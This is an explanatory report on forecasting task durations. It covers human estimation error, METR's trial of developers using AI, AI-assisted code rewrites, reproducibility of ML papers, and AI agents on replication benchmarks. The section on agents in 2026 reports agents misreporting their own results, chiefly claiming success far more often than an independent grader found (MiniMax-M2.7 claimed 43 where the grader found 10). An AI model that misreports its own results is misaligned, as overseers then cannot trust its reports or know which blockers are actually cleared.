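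Skew alone can cause this, as in the earlier plan of ten one-week tasks. With a median ratio of 1 and a σ of 0.69, the mean ratio is 1.27, which is close to the average overrun of about 30% in the surveys of whole projects. SiP may have avoided the problem because its longest estimates, which accounted for the most hours, were too high on average. Cullum reports that SiP never missed a release deadline, although developers sometimes worked overtime or left functionality out.

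The most uncertain task can account for a large share of a project's expected time. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) gives an example of seven tasks, each with a median of one week. Three have a σ of 0.5, three have a σ of 1 and one has a σ of 2. The expected total is 15.7 weeks, and the last task accounts for 7.4 of them. In a research plan, that task would probably be the unsolved problem.

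Estimates sometimes omit work entirely. In Jørgensen's study, one estimator forgot to include helping the customer with acceptance testing, and the task took 437 hours instead of 160. Nichols found that some teams in the stopwatch data put placeholders in their plans for faults that later tests might reveal, but never estimated them.

Joining the parts together also takes time. In the data that Jones and Nichols analysed, a package of work with twice as many tasks took about 16% longer for the same total estimate. This is what we'd expect if dividing up work creates extra work, though the packages with more tasks may just have been harder.

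A company can estimate the effort for each task accurately and still deliver late, because waiting and other duties add days without adding hours to the task. Nichols considers 14 hours a week of direct work on tasks good and 20 hours the best that teams achieve, because meetings and other duties take up the rest. At 14 hours a week, one person needs almost three weeks to finish 40 hours of tasks. Tasks that stayed open for more than a couple of weeks were usually too big or waiting for something.

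### Language models as estimators

Language models can now produce estimates for thousands of tasks at little cost. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used the AI company's Claude models to estimate how long the work in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. To check the accuracy of such estimates, the researchers used 1,000 tickets (short descriptions of a bug or feature) from the issue trackers of open-source projects, each with a developer's estimate and a recorded time. The developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only a title and a description.

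| Estimator | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tickets with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude came close to the developers on rank correlation, which measures only whether the estimates put the tickets in the right order. The gap was much wider on the correlation of the logarithms, which also reflects how much longer one ticket is than another. By that measure, the developers' estimates explained 45% of the variance and Claude's explained 21%.

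Claude's estimates were too long overall. They also varied too little, so they were too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. The prompt asked for a number with no explanation, which may have made the estimates less accurate. Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old and did better than its predecessor, so current models may do better still.

In one of Jørgensen's tasks, the estimator expected 6 hours, but unexpected technical and data formatting problems stretched the work to 14.5 hours, an overrun ratio of 2.4. Suppose another ticket also has a 6-hour estimate, in a backlog where estimates and actual times both have a median of 2 hours, and their natural logarithms each have a σ of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The estimate is three times the median, but with this correlation the best guess for the actual time is only half as far from the median on a logarithmic scale, at √3 times the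 median, or about 3.5 hours. Knowing the estimate reduces the uncertainty only slightly, from a σ of 1 to √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. A planner could then give the ticket an 80% range of 1.1 to 10.5 hours, and about one such ticket in twenty would take 14.5 hours or more.

A planner can still use estimates like these to sort tickets, but not to promise a date for any one of them. Of two tickets picked at random, the one with the longer estimate takes longer about two times in three. Totals are more predictable than single tickets. If the errors are independent, the total for 100 tickets with the same estimate has about a two in three chance of being within 11% of its expected value. The correlation doesn't measure bias, because it would stay the same if every developer doubled their estimates.

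Models may do better when they can see the finished work. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had GPT-5 read summaries of coding sessions in which METR staff had used Claude, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. In 34 cases where staff had made their own estimates, GPT-5 was usually within a factor of two or three of them, and gave the longer estimate in most cases. The logarithms of the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83. This can't be compared directly with the developers' 0.67 in Anthropic's test, which was measured against recorded times rather than other people's estimates. Epoch AI, another research group, also uses language models to judge engineers' time, and finds the estimates noisy enough that it relies on medians and broad categories.

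*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks based on which AI models solved them, without anyone having to guess a time. On 170 tasks with known human times, this difficulty explained 81% of the variance in the logarithm of the time, so it can be used to predict human times for new tasks. These predictions are unreliable for tasks that every model fails, which would include many open research problems.

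### AI agents predicting their own running time

As AI agents do more of the programming, planners also need to know how long the agents will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to predict how long they would take on 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs without a time limit. In the table, the typical ratio shows the bias, and the typical miss is the average factor by which forecasts were wrong in either direction.

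| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical ratio of forecast to actual | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3 | 3.8× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 | 2.9× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 | 2.6× |

The agents tend to overestimate how long tasks take, the reverse of the planning fallacy. This bias is fairly small for Astra and Fable, so most of their error is scatter, which a fixed correction can't remove. By comparison, the scatter in Jones's collections of human estimates implies a typical error of about 1.7×, although the tasks were very different.

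Older models had a larger bias. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave several models 68 short tasks, and GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times too long. The models often predicted tens of seconds or minutes for work that took a few seconds. Garikaparthi's explanation is that models learn from text how long tasks take people, but have no way to observe their own speed. GPT-5 also seemed to judge time by difficulty. In 11 pairs where the harder task was quicker, it identified the slower task only twice.

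*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents systematically underestimate how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) a task will use. If the same agents also overestimate how long the task will take, they are probably misjudging their speed rather than being cautious about the work. However, the token and time results come from different experiments, and nobody has yet compared both kinds of forecast on the same runs.

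## Developers predicting their own times with and without AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) used a randomised trial at METR to test how well developers predict how long their work will take and how much AI will help. Sixteen open-source developers did 246 real tasks, using AI tools on some and not on others. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. After the trial, they still thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

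### How the trial worked

On average, the developers had contributed to their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs, new features and other work they wanted to do anyway, and split large jobs into pieces of two hours or less where they could. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on the task, so the flip couldn't influence the forecasts.

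On the AI tasks, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Developers reported the hours they spent actively working, including any changes they made after another developer reviewed the code, but not the time they spent waiting for the review.

One developer had to fix a sentence-splitting function that treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer predicted that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes.

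### Forecasts and actual times

| | Tasks | Average forecast | Average actual time | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI allowed | 136 | 87 min | about 135 min | 1.56 |
| AI not allowed | 110 | 106 min | about 101 min | 0.95 |

Becker and colleagues report that tasks took 2.0 hours on average, and that the raw average was 34% higher with AI than without it. The actual times in the table are calculated from these two figures. Tasks done without AI took slightly less time than the developers had forecast, but those done with AI took over 50% longer than forecast. They also took longer than the 116 minutes that the developers had expected them to take without AI.

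The raw gap of 34% is larger than the headline figure of 19% because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. By the developers' own forecasts, they would have taken 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other group. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time. Developers took an estimated 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The trial is fairly good evidence that AI didn't save these developers time, but it doesn't establish the size of the slowdown.

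The developers' mistake about AI is large enough to account for the whole overrun on the AI tasks. They expected AI to multiply their time by 0.76, but the actual multiplier was about 1.19. That is about 1.57 times what they expected, almost the same as the overrun ratio in the table.

Experts outside the trial were further off. The researchers asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, gave them a detailed description of the study and paid them more for accurate answers. The economists predicted an average time saving of 39% and the machine learning experts 38%.

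Earlier experiments would also have led the experts to expect a speedup. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, developers worked 56% faster with AI, but they were writing a very basic web server, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs. An outside view based on such experiments would have failed here, because writing small programs from scratch is a poor reference class for repairing a large, mature project.

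### Ranking tasks and judging a tool

The developers were much better at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times on tasks with AI and 0.59 on tasks without it. A correlation doesn't measure bias, so the forecasts for the AI tasks could be more than a third too low overall and still correlate slightly better with the actual times than the forecasts for the tasks without AI.

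The developers had some idea of which tasks AI would help with. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they predicted time savings of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. This is only suggestive, because it comes from splitting a small sample into smaller groups. But it fits the other results, in which developers judged the differences between tasks reasonably well and were wrong about the average effect of AI.

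A manager could use forecasts like these to decide which tasks to do first. To set a date for the AI tasks, the manager would have done better to use the forecast without AI, which was 14% below the actual time, than the forecast with AI, which was 36% below it.

Experience with the tools didn't correct the developers' mistaken belief that AI saved them time, probably because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken with or without AI instead. If AI had saved them 20%, the tasks they did with it would have taken about 169 minutes on average without it. The developers had forecast 116 minutes, and their forecasts for the tasks they did without AI were nearly right. They had the information to notice this inconsistency, but busy developers have little reason to do the calculation.

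The developers' belief in the tools may also have contributed to the slowdown, since they were free to stop using AI whenever it got in the way. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the code and did the work without AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks checking and cleaning up what the AI had written. Some may have accepted slower work because it felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

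### Limits and objections

Becker and colleagues caution against generalising from the slowdown, which they think happened partly because the developers knew the code well and the projects were large. The developers reported that AI helped most with unfamiliar work, such as a type of test that one of them had never written. This matters for research because researchers often face unfamiliar problems.

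The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. This is evidence against the common objection that AI slowed the developers down because they didn't know how to use the tools. The only developer who had reported more than 50 hours of experience did work faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks to the most experienced group reduced its speedup from about 25% to roughly zero, but two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

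The developers timed themselves, and they knew what the trial was about. Timing errors probably didn't cause the slowdown, because the lengths of the screen recordings showed almost the same one. It's harder to rule out that developers did more work on the tasks where they could use AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on those tasks, although this difference could be due to chance, and longer code isn't necessarily better.

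Abandoned tasks are a bigger problem for measuring the accuracy of the forecasts than for comparing the two groups. Developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. The averages exclude all of these censored cases, so the forecasts without AI were probably somewhat worse than the ratio of 0.95 suggests. The ratio also comes from short tasks, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found little bias on small programming jobs in general.

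### The repeat in late 2025

The original trial measured the slowdown with AI tools from early 2025. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the original group, and collected more than 800 tasks. The following February, METR (2026) reported that the new results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part in METR's study. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

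In the raw results, developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the tasks missing from the data were the ones developers expected AI to help with most.

That argument holds only if developers can tell which tasks those are. The first trial gives it some support, since the tasks with the largest predicted savings were also the ones that AI didn't slow down. But the trial doesn't show that the savings are as large as developers expect, such as two hours instead of 20. The original group's forecast of a 24% saving was badly wrong in early 2025 but lies within their later confidence interval. It may have become roughly right within a year simply because the tools improved.

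### Speed and value in METR's 2026 survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much value they produced with AI compared to without it, and the median estimates were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much.

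The speedup on tasks can differ from the increase in the value of the work, because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours in a week, 30 on her main project and 10 on charts and small tools. Without AI, the project work would have taken 45 hours and the charts and tools 75, so she has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, a speedup of three. But she would never have spent 75 hours on charts and tools. If they are worth as much to her as 15 hours of work on the main project without AI, the value of her week has risen from 40 hours' worth to 60, or 1.5 times.

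A planner who used the threefold speedup to predict when the main project will finish would expect it too early. In this example, she gets only 1.5 times as much done per hour on the main project, and she now spends fewer hours on it.

The respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate falls in the period when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's trial. The results don't contradict each other, because the two groups did different work and value isn't the same as speed. But both groups reported a benefit when looking back on that period, and the trial found no such benefit for its developers.

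METR has other reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. It looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed a tenfold or greater increase in value on at least two questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew from the trial how easily people overestimate the benefit, or because they gave that result too much weight.

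### Rewrites that made past durations a poor guide

Two large projects in 2026 went much faster than earlier experience suggested. Both were rewrites, in which engineers translate a working program into another programming language. Companies used to avoid rewrites because they took a long time and added nothing that customers could see.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes converting Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig. Sumner set aside a week to test whether a new Claude model could do the job, and at first he didn't expect it to work. He monitored up to 64 copies of Claude working in parallel and merged the new version after 11 days, once it had passed all of Bun's tests. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about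 a year to do the work by hand, about 33 times as long.

GitHub's rewrite took longer, but it also finished far sooner than its estimate. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how the company rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as 800,000 lines of Rust. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) puts the time at about 14.5 weeks, during which GitHub kept releasing new versions. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two (*The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex, 2026). By that estimate, the rewrite was about four to seven times as fast in calendar time. The saving in effort is less clear. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, but that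 engineer had a team's support.

Nobody did either rewrite by hand, so the comparison figures are estimates. The people who made the estimates already knew how well the AI had done, and they worked for companies that sell AI coding tools. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.) METR's trial shows that developers can misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI. Companies are also less likely to write about rewrites that failed.

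However, such errors are too small to explain the whole gap for Bun. If Sumner's estimate were four times too long, the rewrite by hand would still have taken three months, eight times as long as the actual rewrite. The planning fallacy also suggests that estimates for large projects done by hand tend to be too short, which would make the true gap wider.

The definition of "finished" matters more. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed, and the new code had 11 rounds of security review after the merge. On 8 July, 66 days after the work began, Bun still offered the Rust version only as a test build. That is less than a fifth of the estimated year, though the estimate may not have included this later work either.

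Sumner also writes that without AI his team would never have done the rewrite and would have kept fixing the old version's bugs one at a time. The rewrite therefore illustrates the difference between speed and value in METR's survey. It was perhaps 33 times as fast as a rewrite by hand, but the team didn't finish any planned work a year sooner.

In METR's trial, developers who allowed for help from AI predicted times that were much too short, but someone estimating the Bun rewrite in 2026 from past rewrites would have predicted a time that was much too long. AI tools had improved a great deal between the trial and the rewrite, but the rewrite was also unusually well suited to AI. The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and Bun's tests made more than a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. At one point the new code had about 16,000 compiler errors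 (faults that stop a program from being built), which Sumner could divide among 64 copies of Claude.

A diverged training run offers much less of this. No existing solution shows what the fix should look like, and an AI agent that writes each test in minutes still has to wait a day for the rerun. With enough computers, the team could test all four suspected causes at once and save up to three days. If none of them was the cause, the team would still have to think of another.

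## How long it takes to reimplement a machine learning paper

Reimplementing a machine learning paper falls somewhere between rewriting software and doing open research. Someone has already made the method work, but the paper may leave out important details. Researchers who work without the original code repeatedly run into technical blockers, and one of them has a long record of how his attempts went.

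Edward Raff spent eight years writing a library of machine learning algorithms from scratch. *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (The Gradient, 2020) covers his attempts to implement 255 papers, excluding those whose code he had already looked at or whose authors he knew personally. He obtained results similar to the papers' for 162 of them and failed with the other 93.

An attempt's success can depend on a detail the paper leaves out. Raff emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The replies may not explain the whole difference, because authors are probably less keen to answer questions about results that don't hold up. Still, a blocker of this kind could take a day to clear if someone answers and remain unsolved for years if nobody does, so a single estimate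 of its duration is almost meaningless.

### The time taken

Raff later worked out how long his successful reimplementations had taken (*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, 2021). He took the start dates from Mendeley, a program for organising papers, and the end dates from the history of his code on GitHub. He could date 90 of the 162 successes. The median was 53.5 days, but the mean was 218.8 days because many papers took months or years.

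A mean 4.1 times the median implies a very wide spread. If the times were lognormal, the skewed distribution introduced earlier, the ratio of mean to median would be e^(σ²/2), so

σ = √(2 × ln 4.1) ≈ 1.7

One paper in ten would then take less than about 6 days, and one in ten would take more than about 460 days. The most likely time would be about 3 days.

These figures leave out the failures. Suppose that the 72 undated successes took about as long as the dated ones, and that each of the 93 failures would have taken more than 200 days. The median for all 255 attempts would then be about 200 days, almost four times the median for the successes. The longer figure is more useful to someone about to start on such a paper, because they don't know whether they will succeed.

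### Survival analysis and the Cox model

The papers Raff failed to reproduce are censored cases, so an ordinary average of reproduction times can't include them. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which counts these patients as having lived for at least as long as the study observed them. Raff applied the method to papers, with reproduction in place of death, although some papers might never be reproduced.

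Survival analysis is based on the *hazard*, the rate at which the event happens among cases where it hasn't happened yet. If 100 papers are still unfinished after 50 days of work and Raff finishes two of them the next day, the hazard at that point is about 2% a day. The Cox model relates the hazard to the features of each paper:

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here λ₀(t) is a baseline hazard that can change over time. Each x is a feature, such as whether the paper is easy to read, and its β measures that feature's effect. The model assumes that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at all times. That factor, e^β, is the *hazard ratio*, and a ratio above 1 goes with faster reproduction.

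Raff could estimate the βs without knowing the baseline hazard. Whenever a paper is finished, the fitting procedure compares it with the papers still unfinished after the same number of days. Suppose three papers are unfinished on day 10, and one has a hazard four times that of each of the others. The chance that it will be the next one finished is 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 67%, whatever the baseline. The fitted βs are the ones that make the actual order of finishing most likely.

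If work on a paper stops before the reimplementation succeeds, the paper is censored: it counts as unfinished until the day work stopped, and then drops out of the analysis. It therefore provides evidence that papers with its features take a long time to reimplement, without anyone having to guess when it would have succeeded.

But Raff didn't know how long he had spent on his failures. He assigned each one 218.8 days, the mean for the dated successes, because he thought he had probably spent longer on failures than on successes. Using the median of 53.5 days instead gave similar results. Both versions give every failure the same duration, though he may have given up on some papers within days and persisted with others for years. He also had to exclude the 72 undated successes, so failures make up about half of the papers he analysed but only 36% of his full record.

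The data were fairly consistent with the assumption that each feature has a constant effect. Two of the model's 34 coefficients failed a statistical test of this assumption, about as many as would be expected by chance.

### Which papers were faster

Readability had the clearest effect. The 95% intervals below are approximate and follow from Raff's standard errors.

| Feature of the paper | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
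|---|---|---|
| Excellent readability | 4.46 | 2.2 to 9.2 |
| Good readability | 2.70 | 1.7 to 4.2 |
| Low readability | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.43 |
| Algorithm of low difficulty | 1.56 | 1.0 to 2.4 |
| Algorithm of high difficulty | 0.98 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| No pseudocode (an outline of the program) | 1.97 | 1.3 to 3.0 |
| More diagrams of the idea per page | 3.59 | 0.7 to 19 |

Raff interprets these ratios as differences in time, so that excellent papers took 4.46 times less time to reproduce and poorly written ones 3.7 times more. But a hazard ratio compares the chances of finishing on a given day, and it equals the ratio of the times only if those chances stay constant throughout an attempt. Because so many of the recorded attempts were very long, the chance of finishing probably falls as an attempt goes on, which would make the differences in time even larger.

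A planner couldn't rely on these effects, because Raff rated the papers himself and seems to have done so after trying to reimplement them. He may have rated a paper that worked at once as better written than one that took him a year. The ratio for diagrams is the second largest in the table, but its error is large enough that the result is compatible with no effect.

Raff also tended to reimplement papers faster when their authors had released code, although he hadn't used it. The hazard ratio was 1.52, with an interval of about 0.8 to 2.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Raff suspects that he tried harder when knowing that code existed made him more confident that the result was real. If so, the time needed to clear a blocker depends partly on whether people believe they can clear it.

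Raff scored the model by *concordance*, the share of pairs of papers it ranks correctly by time to reimplement. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The model scored 0.73 on papers held back from the fitting, and a more flexible model based on decision trees scored 0.80.

Concordance, like correlation, doesn't measure bias, so a high score wouldn't mean the predicted dates were accurate. Many of the comparable pairs also consist of a paper Raff reproduced and one he didn't (over 60%, if the times were lognormal). The score may therefore depend more on recognising which papers he could reproduce at all than on telling a two-week job from a six-month one.

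### Spread without forecasts

Raff's data show how widely the times vary but can't be used to measure forecast error, because he didn't record any predictions. A forecaster who knew which papers would take 5 days and which 500 could predict every paper correctly, even though the times have a σ of 1.7. This σ therefore can't be compared with the 0.69 from Jones's collections of programming tasks, which measures how far the actual times were from the estimates.

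The data could still serve as a reference class. Someone who knew only that a paper resembled those Raff successfully reimplemented could give an 80% range of 6 to 460 days. That range is too wide for most planning, but narrowing it much would require evidence about the particular paper.

The range may also not apply to anyone else, because Raff made all the attempts himself. He failed with every paper he tried on Bayesian methods or fairness, but he doesn't think those fields are irreproducible. The times are in calendar days, and Raff worked with interruptions and sometimes on several papers at once, so a paper that took 53 days may have needed only a few days of effort.

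Raff mentions one prediction, about the follow-up study itself. In the acknowledgements, he writes that he "woefully underestimated" how long it would take to analyse the reimplementation times.

GitHub may hold a larger record of research blockers. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected GitHub issues about reproducing machine learning research and used them to test AI models. GitHub records when users open and close each issue, so researchers could also use these records to study how long such problems last.

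### A reimplementation with a recorded estimate

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes a side project to reproduce work by OpenAI and DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In the work he reproduced, a neural network learns from human feedback which behaviour to reward. Matthew Rahtz expected the project to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic. It took about eight months, or 2.7 times his estimate.

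He attributes a large part of the delay to events outside the project, so the overrun in effort was probably smaller than the overrun in calendar time. He suggests doubling even a pessimistic estimate for a side project. Doubling his own estimate would have given six months, which was still too short.

Most of the work was debugging. Getting the program to work in a supposedly simple test environment took four times as long as writing the first version. He spent a couple of months on a single problem. He had forgotten to normalise the images (rescale them to a standard range) before passing them to the network that predicted rewards, and he had also normalised the rewards incorrectly.

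The network's accuracy looked fine, so Rahtz had no clue to the cause and found it almost by accident. Training had improved a great deal when he gave the network the differences between successive video frames, and he asked why. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the background, which suggested a problem with normalisation. He spent nearly all of those two months finding the right idea to test.

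Bad guesses wasted a lot of time because experiments were slow. In ordinary programming, Rahtz could try an idea within minutes and was rarely stuck for more than a couple of days. In this project, a run could take 10 hours, and someone who tested each idea as it occurred to them could lose a week. He made faster progress once he ran fewer experiments and thought longer about each, sometimes for several days without starting a run.

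The results were also partly random. Late in the project, Rahtz ran three copies of a setup that had worked before, and only one of them succeeded. If a correct program trains successfully only one time in three, a team that allows one run for each suspected cause would reject about two-thirds of correct fixes and keep searching for a cause it had already found. It would take eight runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

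Rahtz's project is a single case, and people are more likely to write about a project that surprised them, so his account is better evidence of where the time goes than of how much projects typically overrun.

Organised reproduction efforts could provide more cases, but they usually fix the time in advance, so they measure how much people finish by a deadline. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants, using coding agents, examined 2,226 papers from ICML, a machine learning conference. They fully reproduced 266 papers (12%) and verified at least one claim in 51%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Researchers would have to settle such disagreements before they could say how long a reproduction took.

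### Timed attempts by people

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test for AI agents built at OpenAI, tracked the hours that people spent replicating papers. The researchers recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning to replicate four ICML papers without the authors' code. There were three independent attempts at each paper, and only the best one continued after a week. The researchers graded the work against a long list of small requirements, which they had written with the papers' authors.

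On the three papers where work continued for 48 hours, the best attempts met an average of 41.4% of the requirements, weighted by importance. Forty-eight hours is six working days, though it includes time when experiments ran unattended. Starace and colleagues had written that each replication takes experts at least several days, which fits this result but is a very loose lower bound.

These attempts are best treated as censored at 48 hours. Extrapolating to 100% would be risky because later requirements may be harder than earlier ones, and even the papers' original code probably wouldn't earn full marks. The figure is also for the best of three people, so a typical researcher would probably need longer.

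OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6% on the same three papers. It was ahead of the people at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. They started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper. A forecast of finishing times based on the first hour's progress would have been far too early for o1 and far too late for the people.

Some of the low scores came from AI models stopping too soon. Across all 20 papers in the test, o1 scored 13.2% when it could decide when to finish. Without that option, and when prompted to work in small steps, it scored 24.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score under the original setup, 21.0%.

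### AI agents in 2026

AI agents have improved a lot since then, especially at running existing code. CORE-Bench, a test in which agents rerun a paper's released code, no longer separates the best models. The LLM Stats *PaperBench* leaderboard lists a score of 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, but doesn't specify whether this is for the full test or for an easier version that grades only the code. On the easier version, o1 had already scored 43.4%.

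Agents still do much worse when they have to rebuild the method. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference, and asked them to reproduce one central result from each. The best success rate was 41% for papers with released code, data and a trained model, 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it had to write the code from the paper. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

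More computing time wouldn't have prevented most of the failures. Failed attempts used, on average, 29% of their allowed time on graphics processors, the chips that run the experiments. On the papers with the largest allowance, agents used about 6% of it and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. These papers may also have been harder in other ways, because more of them required a full training run.

Agents often misjudged whether they had finished. They reported success in 128 of the 400 runs, but an independent AI grader found only 73 successes. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, and the grader found 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, with 19 successes to the grader's 27. A manager who recorded when agents reported success would therefore count many blockers as cleared when they weren't.

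The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before spending computing time on it. Such a check can catch an error before it spoils a long run, although Rahtz's bug survived for months while the accuracy he was monitoring looked fine.

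Deciding what to test can matter as much as writing the code. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that replication is open-ended because a paper never contains everything its authors did, so the agent has to work out the missing details. They trained Faraday, a fairly small model, to direct GPT-5.5, which wrote the code. Each task gave the agent 60 minutes to recreate one figure it couldn't see. On papers about AI for science, which were not in its training tasks, Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of the tasks.

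The 60-minute limit often forced agents to run a smaller version of the original experiment, and they scored higher if they chose a faithful one. The scores therefore measure how well an agent can replicate an experiment in an hour, not how long a full replication would take.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test based on 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more of them than earlier models did, but not all, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. These bugs resemble the diverged training run much more than most programming tasks do. If OpenAI also asked researchers to predict how long each new bug would take to fix, it could measure their forecast errors.

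## The human task times behind METR's time horizon

METR measures AI progress in human working time. Its staff give an AI agent a set of tasks, find out or estimate how long each would take a person, and calculate the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. Forecasters use the growth of time horizons to predict when AI could automate research, so errors in the human times can affect the dates they predict.

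### From task times to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon method with about 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a few seconds. HCAST, a collection of software tasks, supplied 97 that take between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems. In one, the agent starts with a partly scrambled language model and has to recover as much of its performance as possible.

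METR paid software engineers, machine learning specialists and cybersecurity experts to do the tasks, and timed them. It calls these people baseliners and their times human baselines. The baseliners had about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners.

METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of its successful baseline times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary mean is 2.5. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly lognormal and because it predicts the agents' success better. In RE-Bench, baseliners instead had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR set the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours. An agent succeeds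 if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Each agent attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a horizon of four hours and a β of 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

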